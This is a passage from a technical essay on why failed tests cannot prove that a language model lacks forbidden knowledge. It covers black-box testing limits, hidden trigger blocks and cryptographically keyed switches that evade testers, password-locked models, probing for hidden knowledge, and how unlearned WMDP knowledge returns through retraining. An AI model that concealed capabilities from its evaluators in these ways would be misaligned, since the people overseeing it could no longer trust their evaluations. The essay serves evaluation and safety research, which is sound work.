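Wu and colleagues use a 1 to mean an error. For a restriction claim, it is more useful to let a 1 mean that the forbidden knowledge appears on that input. The argument still holds, because the proof doesn't depend on what a 1 means.

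Suppose a model's inputs are numbered from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, and a fair coin toss determines its outputs. On heads, the model outputs 0 for every input. On tails, it outputs 1 for a block of W consecutive inputs at a random position and 0 everywhere else. The testers don't see how the coin lands.

Suppose the testers follow a fixed plan with T queries, in which each query may depend on earlier answers. As long as every answer is 0, the plan leads to the same T inputs whether or not there is a block. The testers discover the block only if one of those inputs lies in it, which has a probability of at most about TW/2ⁿ. If this probability is a quarter or less, the testers see only zeros at least three times out of four, even when the block exists.

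The testers must now name a number within M of the truth, where W is 2M + 1. No number is within M of both 0 and W. If they see only zeros and estimate M or less, they are wrong whenever the block exists and they missed it, which happens at least 3/8 of the time. If they instead estimate more than M, they are wrong whenever there is no block, which is half the time. Choosing queries at random doesn't help, because a random plan is a mixture of fixed plans, each of which fails at least 3/8 of the time.

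For example, let M be 50, so W is 101, and let n be 40. There are about 1.1 trillion inputs, and 101 of them reveal the knowledge. Testers who make 2.7 billion queries, which would take more than 85 years at one per second, miss all 101 with probability at least 3/4. If every query fails, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the model has the knowledge only from 50% to about 43%.

This problem also applies to small models, because a circuit can recognise the block by comparing the input with the block's two endpoints, which takes about a hundred gates for 40-bit inputs. The testers can make far more queries than the model has parts and still learn nothing about the block.

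Forty bits encode only five characters of ordinary text, and real prompts are much longer. There are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A model could reveal K only on a randomly placed block of 10⁴⁵⁸ of them, and a billion queries would still miss the block 99.9% of the time.

### What sampling can certify

Black-box tests are much better at estimating a model's average performance. A random sample gives a good estimate however the model works internally, because failures too rare to appear in the sample are also too rare to change the average much. The 101 revealing inputs change the average by less than one part in 10 billion.

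Wu and colleagues extend this to many environments. Suppose a developer wants to know the average error for each of 1,000 groups of users. The developer has to sample each group separately if the groups ask entirely different questions, but can use one shared sample if their questions overlap. The developer draws this sample from a common pool and, when estimating a group's error, gives more weight to questions that are more common in that group than in the pool. If each group draws evenly from its own half of the pool, going from 10 groups to 1,000 less than doubles the sample size in their bound, at 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only environments that the developer knows about. It also concerns averages, whereas one revealing prompt is enough to refute a restriction claim.

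For some rigid classes of model, random tests can settle even the exact question. A parity function looks at a chosen subset of the input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a model known to compute a parity function outputs either 0 everywhere or 1 on exactly half of all inputs. In the second case, the chance that 20 random tests all return 0 is less than one in a million. No parity function outputs 1 on just 101 inputs, so there can be no small hidden block.

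*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies what evaluators can learn when the developer may have trained on the test questions. In that setting, passing the test doesn't show that a model is accurate, even if the model is almost a parity function. A model could answer the test questions correctly and follow the wrong parity function everywhere else. It would pass the test and be extremely close to a parity function, but it would be wrong about half the time.

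Talwar's remedy is a self-corrector, a procedure that checks an answer indirectly. To check a parity function at input x, the evaluator picks a random input r, asks the model about r, and then asks about x with its bits flipped wherever r has a 1. For a true parity function, the two answers determine the answer at x. Having memorised x doesn't help the model, because neither query looks like x. But the guarantee is again about average scores, so a parity function with 101 exceptions would pass.

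Talwar shows that, without extra queries, a test set the developer may have seen is informative only if a small number of inputs make up most of the model's use. This is often true in practice. In a collection of Reddit posts, 10,000 words account for nearly 93% of all word occurrences, so testing a text-to-speech system on a modest list of words would cover most of its likely use. Restriction claims, however, also have to cover the remaining rare inputs.

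### When real use differs from the tests

An input that is rare in testing may be common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested mostly on clear roads and then sold to someone who lives where it snows. In Srivastava's formal version, the model contains a switch that is turned on by a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of real inputs. With the switch off, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. L is the difference in average loss, or harm, between the switch being on and off.

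Take passive testers first, who draw m random inputs from the test distribution. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ none of these turns the switch on, and the results look the same as a safe model's. Srivastava proves that for either the safe model or the unsafe one, the testers' estimate of the risk in real use must be wrong on average by at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

If one test input in 10,000 turns the switch on, one real input in five does, and L is 1, then after 1,000 tests this comes to about 4.5 percentage points. The real difference in risk between the two models is 20 points.

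Adaptive testers can choose any input they like. To defeat them, Srivastava scatters the triggers over the input space with a hash function, a rule that assigns inputs to the trigger set in an apparently random way. Every query then has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, whatever the testers have learned so far. The bound becomes

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this bound is about 0.002 percentage points, which hardly matters for estimating average risk. It is so much weaker because scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in real use as in testing, so the bound does not depend on δ. But a restriction claim depends on the chance of missing every trigger, which is still at least 90% after 1,000 queries.

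Cryptography can bring back the large gap between testing and use. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Srivastava's model takes two strings as input, and the switch turns on only when the function maps the second string to the first. Someone with the key can make a matching second string for any first string, so every input in real use can be a trigger. Testers without the key have essentially no chance of finding a trigger in a realistic amount of time.

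This barrier holds only if the testers cannot compute the function themselves, as Srivastava states. If they could compute it, they could pick any second string, compute the first from it, and immediately have a trigger. Testers who read the function out of the model's parameters could do this. The result is therefore most relevant when someone deliberately locks knowledge inside a model that outsiders can only query.

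Srivastava also argues that testers with white-box access can escape these limits using a probe, a classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the switch is on. The probe doesn't have to be perfect. If it flags 80% of triggers, 10% of other inputs, and 24% of real inputs overall, then the true share of triggers among real inputs is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. The paper applies a similar correction to the losses, but that formula is faulty because it can return an average above 1 even when every loss is exactly 1. The paper's exact sample sizes are therefore unreliable.

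The larger problem is that the result assumes a probe that does better than chance and whose accuracy the testers know. To measure how many triggers a probe catches, testers need examples of triggers, and the black-box problem was hard because they lacked such examples. The result also assumes access to samples from real use, but testers who had those could run the model on them and average the losses without a probe.

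### Nobody designs a trained network to fool its testers

The obvious objection to all these theorems is that they concern the worst case. They show that for any testing plan, a large class of models contains at least one on which the plan fails. Srivastava accepts that this doesn't imply that typical trained models behave this way. It is hard to see how training on ordinary text would produce a model that shows some knowledge of psychology on 101 consecutive prompts and on no others. Training text usually states a fact in several wordings, and what a model learns from them tends to carry over to new ones. If K is in the model, a fair share of sensible questions should elicit it.

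This is probably right for many ordinary models and well-known facts, which is why a varied series of failures can be good evidence. But it is a claim about how trained networks store and use what they learn, and the failed tests don't establish it. Its support comes from experience with other models, and that support is weaker if someone has interfered with this one. A developer who trains a model to answer only after a password has deliberately created something very like the hidden interval. A developer who repeatedly tests a model and trains away whatever knowledge it reveals may create one by accident, because this process favours models that pass those particular tests.

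The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, is willing to use samples to learn about the data a model will meet, such as how often people ask for help with homework, because those facts weren't selected to impress anyone. But training has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, so ARC's rule is never to assume that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its seen behaviour.

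Under these theorems, a failed test can still support the claim that a model lacks knowledge, but only together with a premise that connects the tested inputs to the untested ones. Liu calls such premises bridge assumptions in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*. They include trusted evidence from outside the model's behaviour and restrictions on its structure.

### What knowledge of structure would have to supply

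A structural premise can support a restriction claim only if it rules out small hidden regions, as the parity premise does. For example, it might guarantee that any network of a given kind that reveals K at all does so on at least 1% of some set of test prompts. A few hundred independent failures would then be strong evidence of absence.

Related guarantees exist for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves that if two simplified transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on every string up to some length C, they agree on all longer strings too. If one of the two never reveals K, testers who checked the other on every string up to length C could be certain whether it ever does. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of just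 ten tokens, and C is far larger than ten. For a model with 32 layers, that vocabulary and otherwise typical dimensions, the formula gives a C of roughly 10¹¹⁵ tokens, even with its unspecified constant set to 1.

In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for idealised transformers whose attention becomes more precise as the input grows. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system accepts any input at all, even given its complete program. Their proof turns equations in whole numbers into programs that accept a string only if the counts of its letters solve the equation, and mathematicians have known for decades that no algorithm can tell which of these equations have solutions. Real computers work with fixed precision, so these results don't apply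 to them literally. With fixed precision, Yang and colleagues find that a sufficient length exists but can be exponential in the size of the program.

A different approach is to work out rare behaviour from the parameters. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), a separate group at ARC, did this for simple feedforward networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They approximated the distribution of the activations one layer at a time, without running any inputs through the network. For some networks this was more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and the advantage grew as the events became rarer, as someone looking for a hidden interval would want. But the networks' parameters were random, so the method did not have to deal with any learned structure.

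Trained networks are much harder to understand. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models released in January 2026, the largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers. A substantial effort failed to explain a 432-parameter model that does the same for ten numbers. In August 2026, Hilton, one of ARC's researchers, still described models with dozens to hundreds of parameters as remarkably challenging to interpret, and frontier language models have many billions of parameters.

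Better tools might still fail on a finished model. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a model's parameters this thoroughly, white-box access would be no more useful than black-box access. ARC therefore plans to record a network's structure as it forms during training, although it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use such a record. Testers who receive only the finished model would not have this record.

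## Facts a model has stored but does not produce when asked

The proofs about hidden regions don't show how often an ordinary, untampered model fails to produce what it knows, but researchers have measured this for simple facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a bus. A fact is encoded if the model's parameters store it, whether or not the model can produce it. The model recalls an encoded fact when it produces that fact in answer to a question. In early 2026, even the strongest models failed to recall a large share of the facts they encoded.

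### Right answers that 1,000 samples never contained

Asking a question once and marking the reply is a crude way to measure knowledge, because the reply depends on wording and chance. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead measured how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. For each question they collected many plausible answers and gave every answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

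R = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

If R is 1, every right answer outranks every wrong one. R depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, such as its probability of generating the answer, or of replying "correct" when asked whether the answer is right. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations, trained to predict whether the answer is right. If the probe ranks answers better than any external score does, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

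One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The paper lists two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B, one of the models in the study, gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1.2% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. By these probabilities, the right answer scored higher than the wrong one in three of the eight pairs. It scored higher in five pairs when the model judged each answer in turn, and in all eight when the probe scored the answers.

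The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, which are hard to guess and have one clear answer. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered every question 1,000 times. A fourth model graded the answers, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its grades by hand. If the reference answer was missing from the samples, they added it before scoring. On average, R was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so models seem to differ a lot in how much of their knowledge external scores miss.

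On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. That share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

After 1,000 failures and no successes, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 0.3%, and these results are consistent with that bound. Yet on the stricter count, the probe ranked the right answer first for about one in eight of the questions where every sampled answer was wrong.

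The study also allows a rough estimate of the size of repeated sampling's blind spot. Gekhman and colleagues got 23.7% of the questions right when they chose the sampled answer that the probe scored highest, and 32.0% when they added the missing reference answers. So for about a quarter of the questions that the probe could get right, it needed an answer that sampling had not supplied. If the probe's rankings reflect knowledge, the invented 20% chance of a blind spot in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation was about right for small models, obscure facts and a single wording.

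Large samples can also make guesses look like knowledge. A right answer appeared among the samples for 44% of the questions, far more than the probe could pick out, and Gekhman and colleagues suspect that some of these were guesses. A model that names one of the world's roughly 200 capitals at random has a more than 99% chance of naming the right one at least once in 1,000 tries.

### What a good ranking proves

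Because the researchers trained the probe, it may have learned the task instead of reading what the model knows. Hewitt and Liang raised this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) and proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels for comparison. A linear probe that labelled words by part of speech was right 97.2% of the time, but a similar probe scored 71.2% when each word had a random label to memorise.

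*Inside-Out* kept the test facts out of the probe's training set, so memorising could not have helped the probe much. It also trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could already answer, pairing the model's right answer with a wrong one. This was meant to stop the probe from merely learning to recognise easy questions, which is a real danger. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, and often did about as well with a different model's activations as with the model's own. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on one could predict the other's success. A model's own activations had a clear advantage, of about 5%, only on factual questions where the two models disagreed. Ranking several answers to the same question largely avoids this problem, because the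 question is equally hard for all of them.

A right ranking could still be an informed guess. The words "Volvo B58" already suggest Volvo, and a probe that gave higher scores to answers resembling the question would have ranked the right answer higher in all eight pairs. The probe also gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, so it ranked the answer first while rating it more likely wrong than right. Most of the other questions offer fewer clues, and the wrong answers were the model's own attempts, which presumably fit the obvious clues as well. But the added right answers came from a database, so the probe might just be scoring real names above ones the model made up. Testers could check this by adding real but wrong names, such as other authors from the same period.

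Another check is to try the probe on facts that the model could not have learned. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. It reports that the models encoded rare facts with 84% separability, as measured by a probe, but answered only 54% correctly. For the smallest model, probe scores were 80 to 83% on facts from the training data and 61 to 64% on later events. For the largest, they were 71 to 78% and about 51%. A probe that had only learned the task should have done equally well on the later events. However, Ye and colleagues kept only later events that three models got wrong in all 11 attempts, which may have lowered the scores on those events.

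I would take these results as good evidence that models encode facts they don't produce, and as weaker evidence about how many.

A probe that finds nothing is much less informative. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the consensus is that such a result shows only that a linear classifier could not read the property at the chosen point in the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes fail to transfer between markedly different domains, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that they perform worse as the wording becomes less like the model's training text. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) found that common probing methods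 sometimes do worse than asking the model directly.

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on facts that the model had stated correctly, which makes their method hard to use for testing a restriction claim. Testers who have never elicited a fact in the forbidden domain have no such examples, so they must use a probe trained on another domain and hope that it transfers.

### Encoded in one context, missing in another

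*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each fact. Each model answered every question eight times, both with and without thinking, and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. The method needs no probe, so the study could include models whose parameters are secret.

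One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. Two of the ten questions test encoding. In the first, the model has to continue the Wikipedia article from just before Paterson's name. The second gives the same context and then asks for the name. Four more questions test knowledge without the article. Two ask who the bassist was and two ask which band Paterson formed, each in a formal and a conversational wording. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

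A model encodes the fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and knows it only if it passes all four knowledge questions. One pass is enough for encoding because the opening of the Wikipedia article doesn't contain Paterson's name, so a model that supplies it in one context must have stored it in its parameters, even if it fails in another. Knowing requires all four because it means reliable access, and a model that can name Paterson only when given the article is not much use to someone asking an ordinary question. Calderon and colleagues don't allow thinking in the encoding tests, because a model might use it to work out a fact that it never stored.

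| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 37% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | 2% |

The strongest models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but did not otherwise know. Making a model bigger mostly helped it store more facts. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but not recalled even with thinking rose from 13% to 32%.

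A single success refutes a restriction claim, so encoding is the relevant standard for such claims. But the verdict "not encoded" is a null result from two tests with eight attempts each. The pass mark weakens it further, because a model that correctly completes the article in four of eight attempts, and does no better on the other test, counts as not encoding a fact it has produced several times.

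Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss encoded facts. GPT-5-mini failed the encoding tests on 17% of the facts, but with thinking it passed all four knowledge questions on nearly a fifth of those. It may have inferred the answers, or the tests may have missed facts it had encoded. The 85% figure for the smallest Gemma model therefore probably overstates how many of the facts it lacks.

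### Rare facts, reversed questions and unfamiliar wording

Calderon and colleagues used page views to separate popular facts from rare ones. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones. This supports the lesson from the snake surveys that a detection rate measured on easy cases is too high for hard ones.

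Models can also learn "A is B" and then fail to answer questions that start from B, a tendency researchers call the "reversal curse". In the Wikipedia study, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article, and 74% when it ran the other way. When models could choose from four options, reversed questions were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer to reversed questions.

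That conclusion may be too strong, because multiple-choice questions can give away part of the answer. The reversed question about Paterson is which band he formed with "three former members of Friends Again", and one of the four options is Friends Again. A model can rule that option out without knowing anything about Paterson.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with multi-token answers. But the first token is also a clue. Someone who learns that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can easily guess Paris. So in four of the models, the researchers compared the right first token with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned a similar probability.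 The models continued more confidently from the right token in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models seem to recognise some answers that they can't start, but much of the improvement may still come from the clue.

Findings on whether wording matters appear to conflict. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons between their formal and conversational questions. By contrast, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a small model on invented capitals, always in sentences like "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed that sentence correctly for 99.5% of the facts they tested, but got none right when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:". Training for four times as long made no difference.

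The model had clearly stored the capitals, because changing the end of the list entry from a colon to "is" raised its accuracy to about 95%. Jang and colleagues also reached that accuracy by replacing the network's activations just before the answer with those from the familiar sentence. A second model first saw other facts in five formats, then learned the same new capitals from the same plain sentences. It answered 97.7% of the list entries correctly.

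This may explain the disagreement, since large commercial models have been trained on facts in many formats, and both wordings in the comparison were ordinary questions. Calderon and colleagues also compared overall success rates, which can match even if each wording reveals some facts that the other misses. A model trained on a narrow set of documents, such as the invented engineering system that learned about memory from keypad specifications, is probably more like the small model. That is a problem because developers who want an ignorant system are likely to train it on narrow data.

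### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Reasoning helps models recall simple facts, such as where a band played its first concert, which is surprising because this takes no chain of reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, so the parameters were the same in both conditions. For each question in two sets of 1,000, the researchers drew up to 100 samples and checked whether at least one was right. Reasoning increased the share of questions with a right answer for every model on both sets, nearly doubling it in some cases, and the advantage often grew with the number of samples. Drawing more samples without reasoning was therefore a poor substitute for turning it on. Questions that required several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that the models were mostly recalling answers rather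 than deducing them.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the improvement didn't come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. Adding more filler raised accuracy up to a point, about 2,000 tokens on one of the sets, and then began to lower it.

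The content of the reasoning also matters. The researchers extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning turned off. This worked considerably better than meaningless text of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the seventh king when given meaningless text, but answered correctly when given a list of the earlier kings. Such a list may help the model recall the answer, but it also rules out wrong answers.

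Thinking can also cause a model to answer incorrectly. On one set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that models fail to recall some facts after thinking that they can recall without it. A test that only records answers given after thinking could therefore miss facts that a model would produce if it answered directly.

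### Variations to run before reporting a failure

Trying several kinds of question is affordable. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of their full set of tests at about $500 for a frontier model. For each fact that matters, testers should vary at least the following:

- Wording. Use direct questions, unfinished sentences, list entries and dialogue, and change the last few words before the answer in particular. Two polite versions of the same question are not enough.
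- Direction. Ask for the reagent given the procedure, and for the procedure given the reagent.
- Original context. Give the model the opening of a document that it may have trained on, cut off just before the fact, and let it continue. Check that the text doesn't imply the answer.
- Recognition. Ask the model to choose the right answer from several real and plausible ones, in shuffled order, and to judge each one separately. Run the same test on facts that it cannot have learned, to see how often it succeeds by guessing. Supplying the first token of the answer is a useful extra, provided that testers also try wrong tokens that are equally plausible.
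- Thinking. Run every question with thinking on and off. If the model still fails, add related facts to the prompt that don't reveal the answer.
- Sample count. Take perhaps a hundred samples of each variation before taking thousands of any one. When the range of possible answers is small, count a success only if the right answer appears more often than guessing would explain.

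## Training the model to answer, and telling recovery from teaching

Unlike changes to the wording, the context or the number of samples, fine-tuning on questions paired with correct answers changes the model's parameters. Instead of searching for a wording that works, testers can choose almost any wording and train the model to respond to it. Training can also remove a habit of refusing, which every prompt would otherwise have to get around.

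Very little training may be enough to bring out an ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Adjusting thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 32-bit precision, 100 parameters hold 3,200 bits, as much as 400 characters of plain text. It is hard to fit much new knowledge into that space, so the models probably had much of the ability already.

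### When the test teaches the answer

A correct answer after fine-tuning is harder to interpret than a correct answer from prompting, because the training may have taught the model the answer, either directly or through facts that imply it.

Training can also teach a model to guess. Researchers often use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to check whether a model has lost such knowledge. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which retraining had improved a model's accuracy, compared with 14% of the other questions. Some of the apparent recovery was probably the model learning to pick long answers.

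The kind of training testers used doesn't establish whether it recovered an ability or taught a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and an algorithm rewards the good ones, may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

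A more promising approach is to measure how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training. They propose a quantity that may separate the two. Go through the training examples in order and, just before training on each one, record the model's loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer. After training, measure the finished model's average loss on new examples. Then

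EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example *i* just before training on it − average final loss on new examples)

Excess description length (EDL) is measured in bits. Suppose every question has four options and the model starts by guessing, so each right answer has a probability of 1/4 and a loss of 2 bits. If the model already has the ability and one example is enough to elicit it, every later loss is close to zero and the EDL is about 2 bits. If the model has to learn the skill over 1,000 examples, with its loss falling steadily from 2 bits to zero, the EDL is about 1,000 bits. *Bits That Count* (2026) compared the two cases in several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and in many cases a few bits from a single example elicited a large part of it.

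This works for skills, where practice on some examples helps with others, but isolated facts are different. If a model lacks 1,000 unrelated facts, learning 999 of them doesn't help it with the last. Its loss on each new fact stays at 2 bits, so the EDL is about zero however long the training goes on. Donoway and colleagues make the same point about random labels. So when the facts are unrelated, any real improvement on questions left out of the training is a sign that the model already had the answers.

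### Training on some facts and testing on others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) turned this into a test. Testers collect facts that nobody could infer from one another or from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They split the facts at random into a training set, T, and a held-out set, V, then fine-tune the model on T and ask it about V. Training on T can't supply the answers to V, so a model that lacks them should keep guessing.

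Deeb and Roger designed the test to check unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. They define complete removal as

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer to a question, θ is the original model's parameters, U(θ) is the parameters after unlearning, and I is mutual information. In words, if the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead, the parameters after unlearning would be the same, apart from the randomness of training.

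They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, an open model, using several collections of facts, including the years of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. One method trained the model away from the forbidden text, one disrupted its activations when it processed that text, and one trained it on wrong answers. The researchers then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. They compared its accuracy with that of the original model after the same retraining:

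recovery rate = (accuracy on V, unlearned then retrained) / (accuracy on V, original then retrained)

For facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. Most of the facts had remained in the parameters. Much harsher unlearning was not much more effective. When the researchers strengthened one method until the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, the model still recovered most of the years it was supposed to forget.

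Guessing alone can raise the recovery rate well above zero. If the original model gets 64% of four-option questions right, a model that guesses every time has a recovery rate of 39%. As a control, Deeb and Roger also invented birthdays for fictional people, took a model that had never seen them, and trained it on T alone. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A restriction claim based on this design needs a similar control to reveal the kind of clue that Sondej and Yang found in WMDP. Testers should count only improvement beyond the control model's.

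Training on T reveals V only if whatever blocks one group of facts also blocks the other. Deeb and Roger tested a difficult case, a model that hid some birthdays but not others, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. But they acknowledge that retraining might recover nothing if a model hid each fact in a separate part of the network. A null result from this test is therefore better evidence of removal than a null result from prompts, but it isn't proof.

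The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, which rules out skills such as programming. It is hard to apply to psychology too. Testers could train the engineering system on some published reaction times and ask about others, but a developer would most like to know whether the system has a general understanding of what people notice and want, and facts about that follow from one another.

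### Unlearning as a record of failed claims

A developer who says that unlearning worked because the model now fails the test is inferring that the model lacks knowledge from a failure to elicit it. Unlearning provides the best available record of how such claims turn out, because researchers have checked dozens of them and found that they hold up poorly.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, July 2026) separates three outcomes. Unlearning may only suppress what the model says, it may weaken the model's internal representations of the knowledge, or it may leave a model equivalent to one trained without the data. The survey found no family of methods that achieves the third. It also concludes that the usual benchmarks register suppression well but can't certify removal.

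Equivalence to a retrained model is a demanding standard, and a model could fail it without containing anything dangerous. But most unlearning methods also fail easier tests. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), nearly all of a model's performance on the WMDP biology questions returned after 200 training steps, and none of the methods tested prevented this. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites work from this year in which Bakman and colleagues recovered knowledge with a single step.

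Ataee and Triantafillou also measured what 12 unlearning methods change inside four models. In one model, three methods changed so little that the researchers class them as having had no effect. By contrast, RMU, a widely used method that disrupts activations, multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 10,000 on the subjects it was meant to remove and by about 100 on neighbouring subjects it was meant to keep. A model in that condition may fail a test because it is damaged. Retraining can repair the damage, and if held-out facts return with the repair, the earlier low score was very weak evidence of what the model had stored.

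Some recent methods have held up much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the reason that knowledge returns so easily. A model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, which many different inputs share. Ordinary unlearning mainly pushes the activations along these shared directions. When someone retrains the model on a few facts, the activations move back, often by more than 90%, and they move back for the other facts as well. Xiao and colleagues' method leaves the shared directions out of the calculation, so the training has to change the many minor directions that are more specific to individual facts. They combined it with Sondej and Yang's technique, which works on a similar principle, and ran Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

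| Questions | Original model | After RMU | RMU, then retrained | After the combined method | Combined method, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Years of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

Before retraining, the two methods look about equally effective on the WMDP questions. Afterwards, the model treated with RMU has regained much of the accuracy it lost, while the other still scores close to chance. The better method also did less damage to general knowledge. In the biology experiment, it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 65.1% to 64.5%, while RMU lowered it to 45.5%.

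This is a real advance because it shows that unlearned knowledge does not always come back, but it is still some way from showing that the knowledge is gone. Xiao and colleagues designed their method to resist retraining, so its success there is weaker evidence that it would resist other ways of recovering knowledge. They leave jailbreak prompts and quantization for future work. Quantization, which stores parameters less precisely, has restored supposedly unlearned knowledge in other studies. The result also depends on details of the method, since accuracy on the biology questions after retraining was 35.4% instead of 26.4% when they left the average activation out of the set of shared directions. The method also removes only listed facts, and Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe across biology and cybersecurity would mean unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than WMDP contains.

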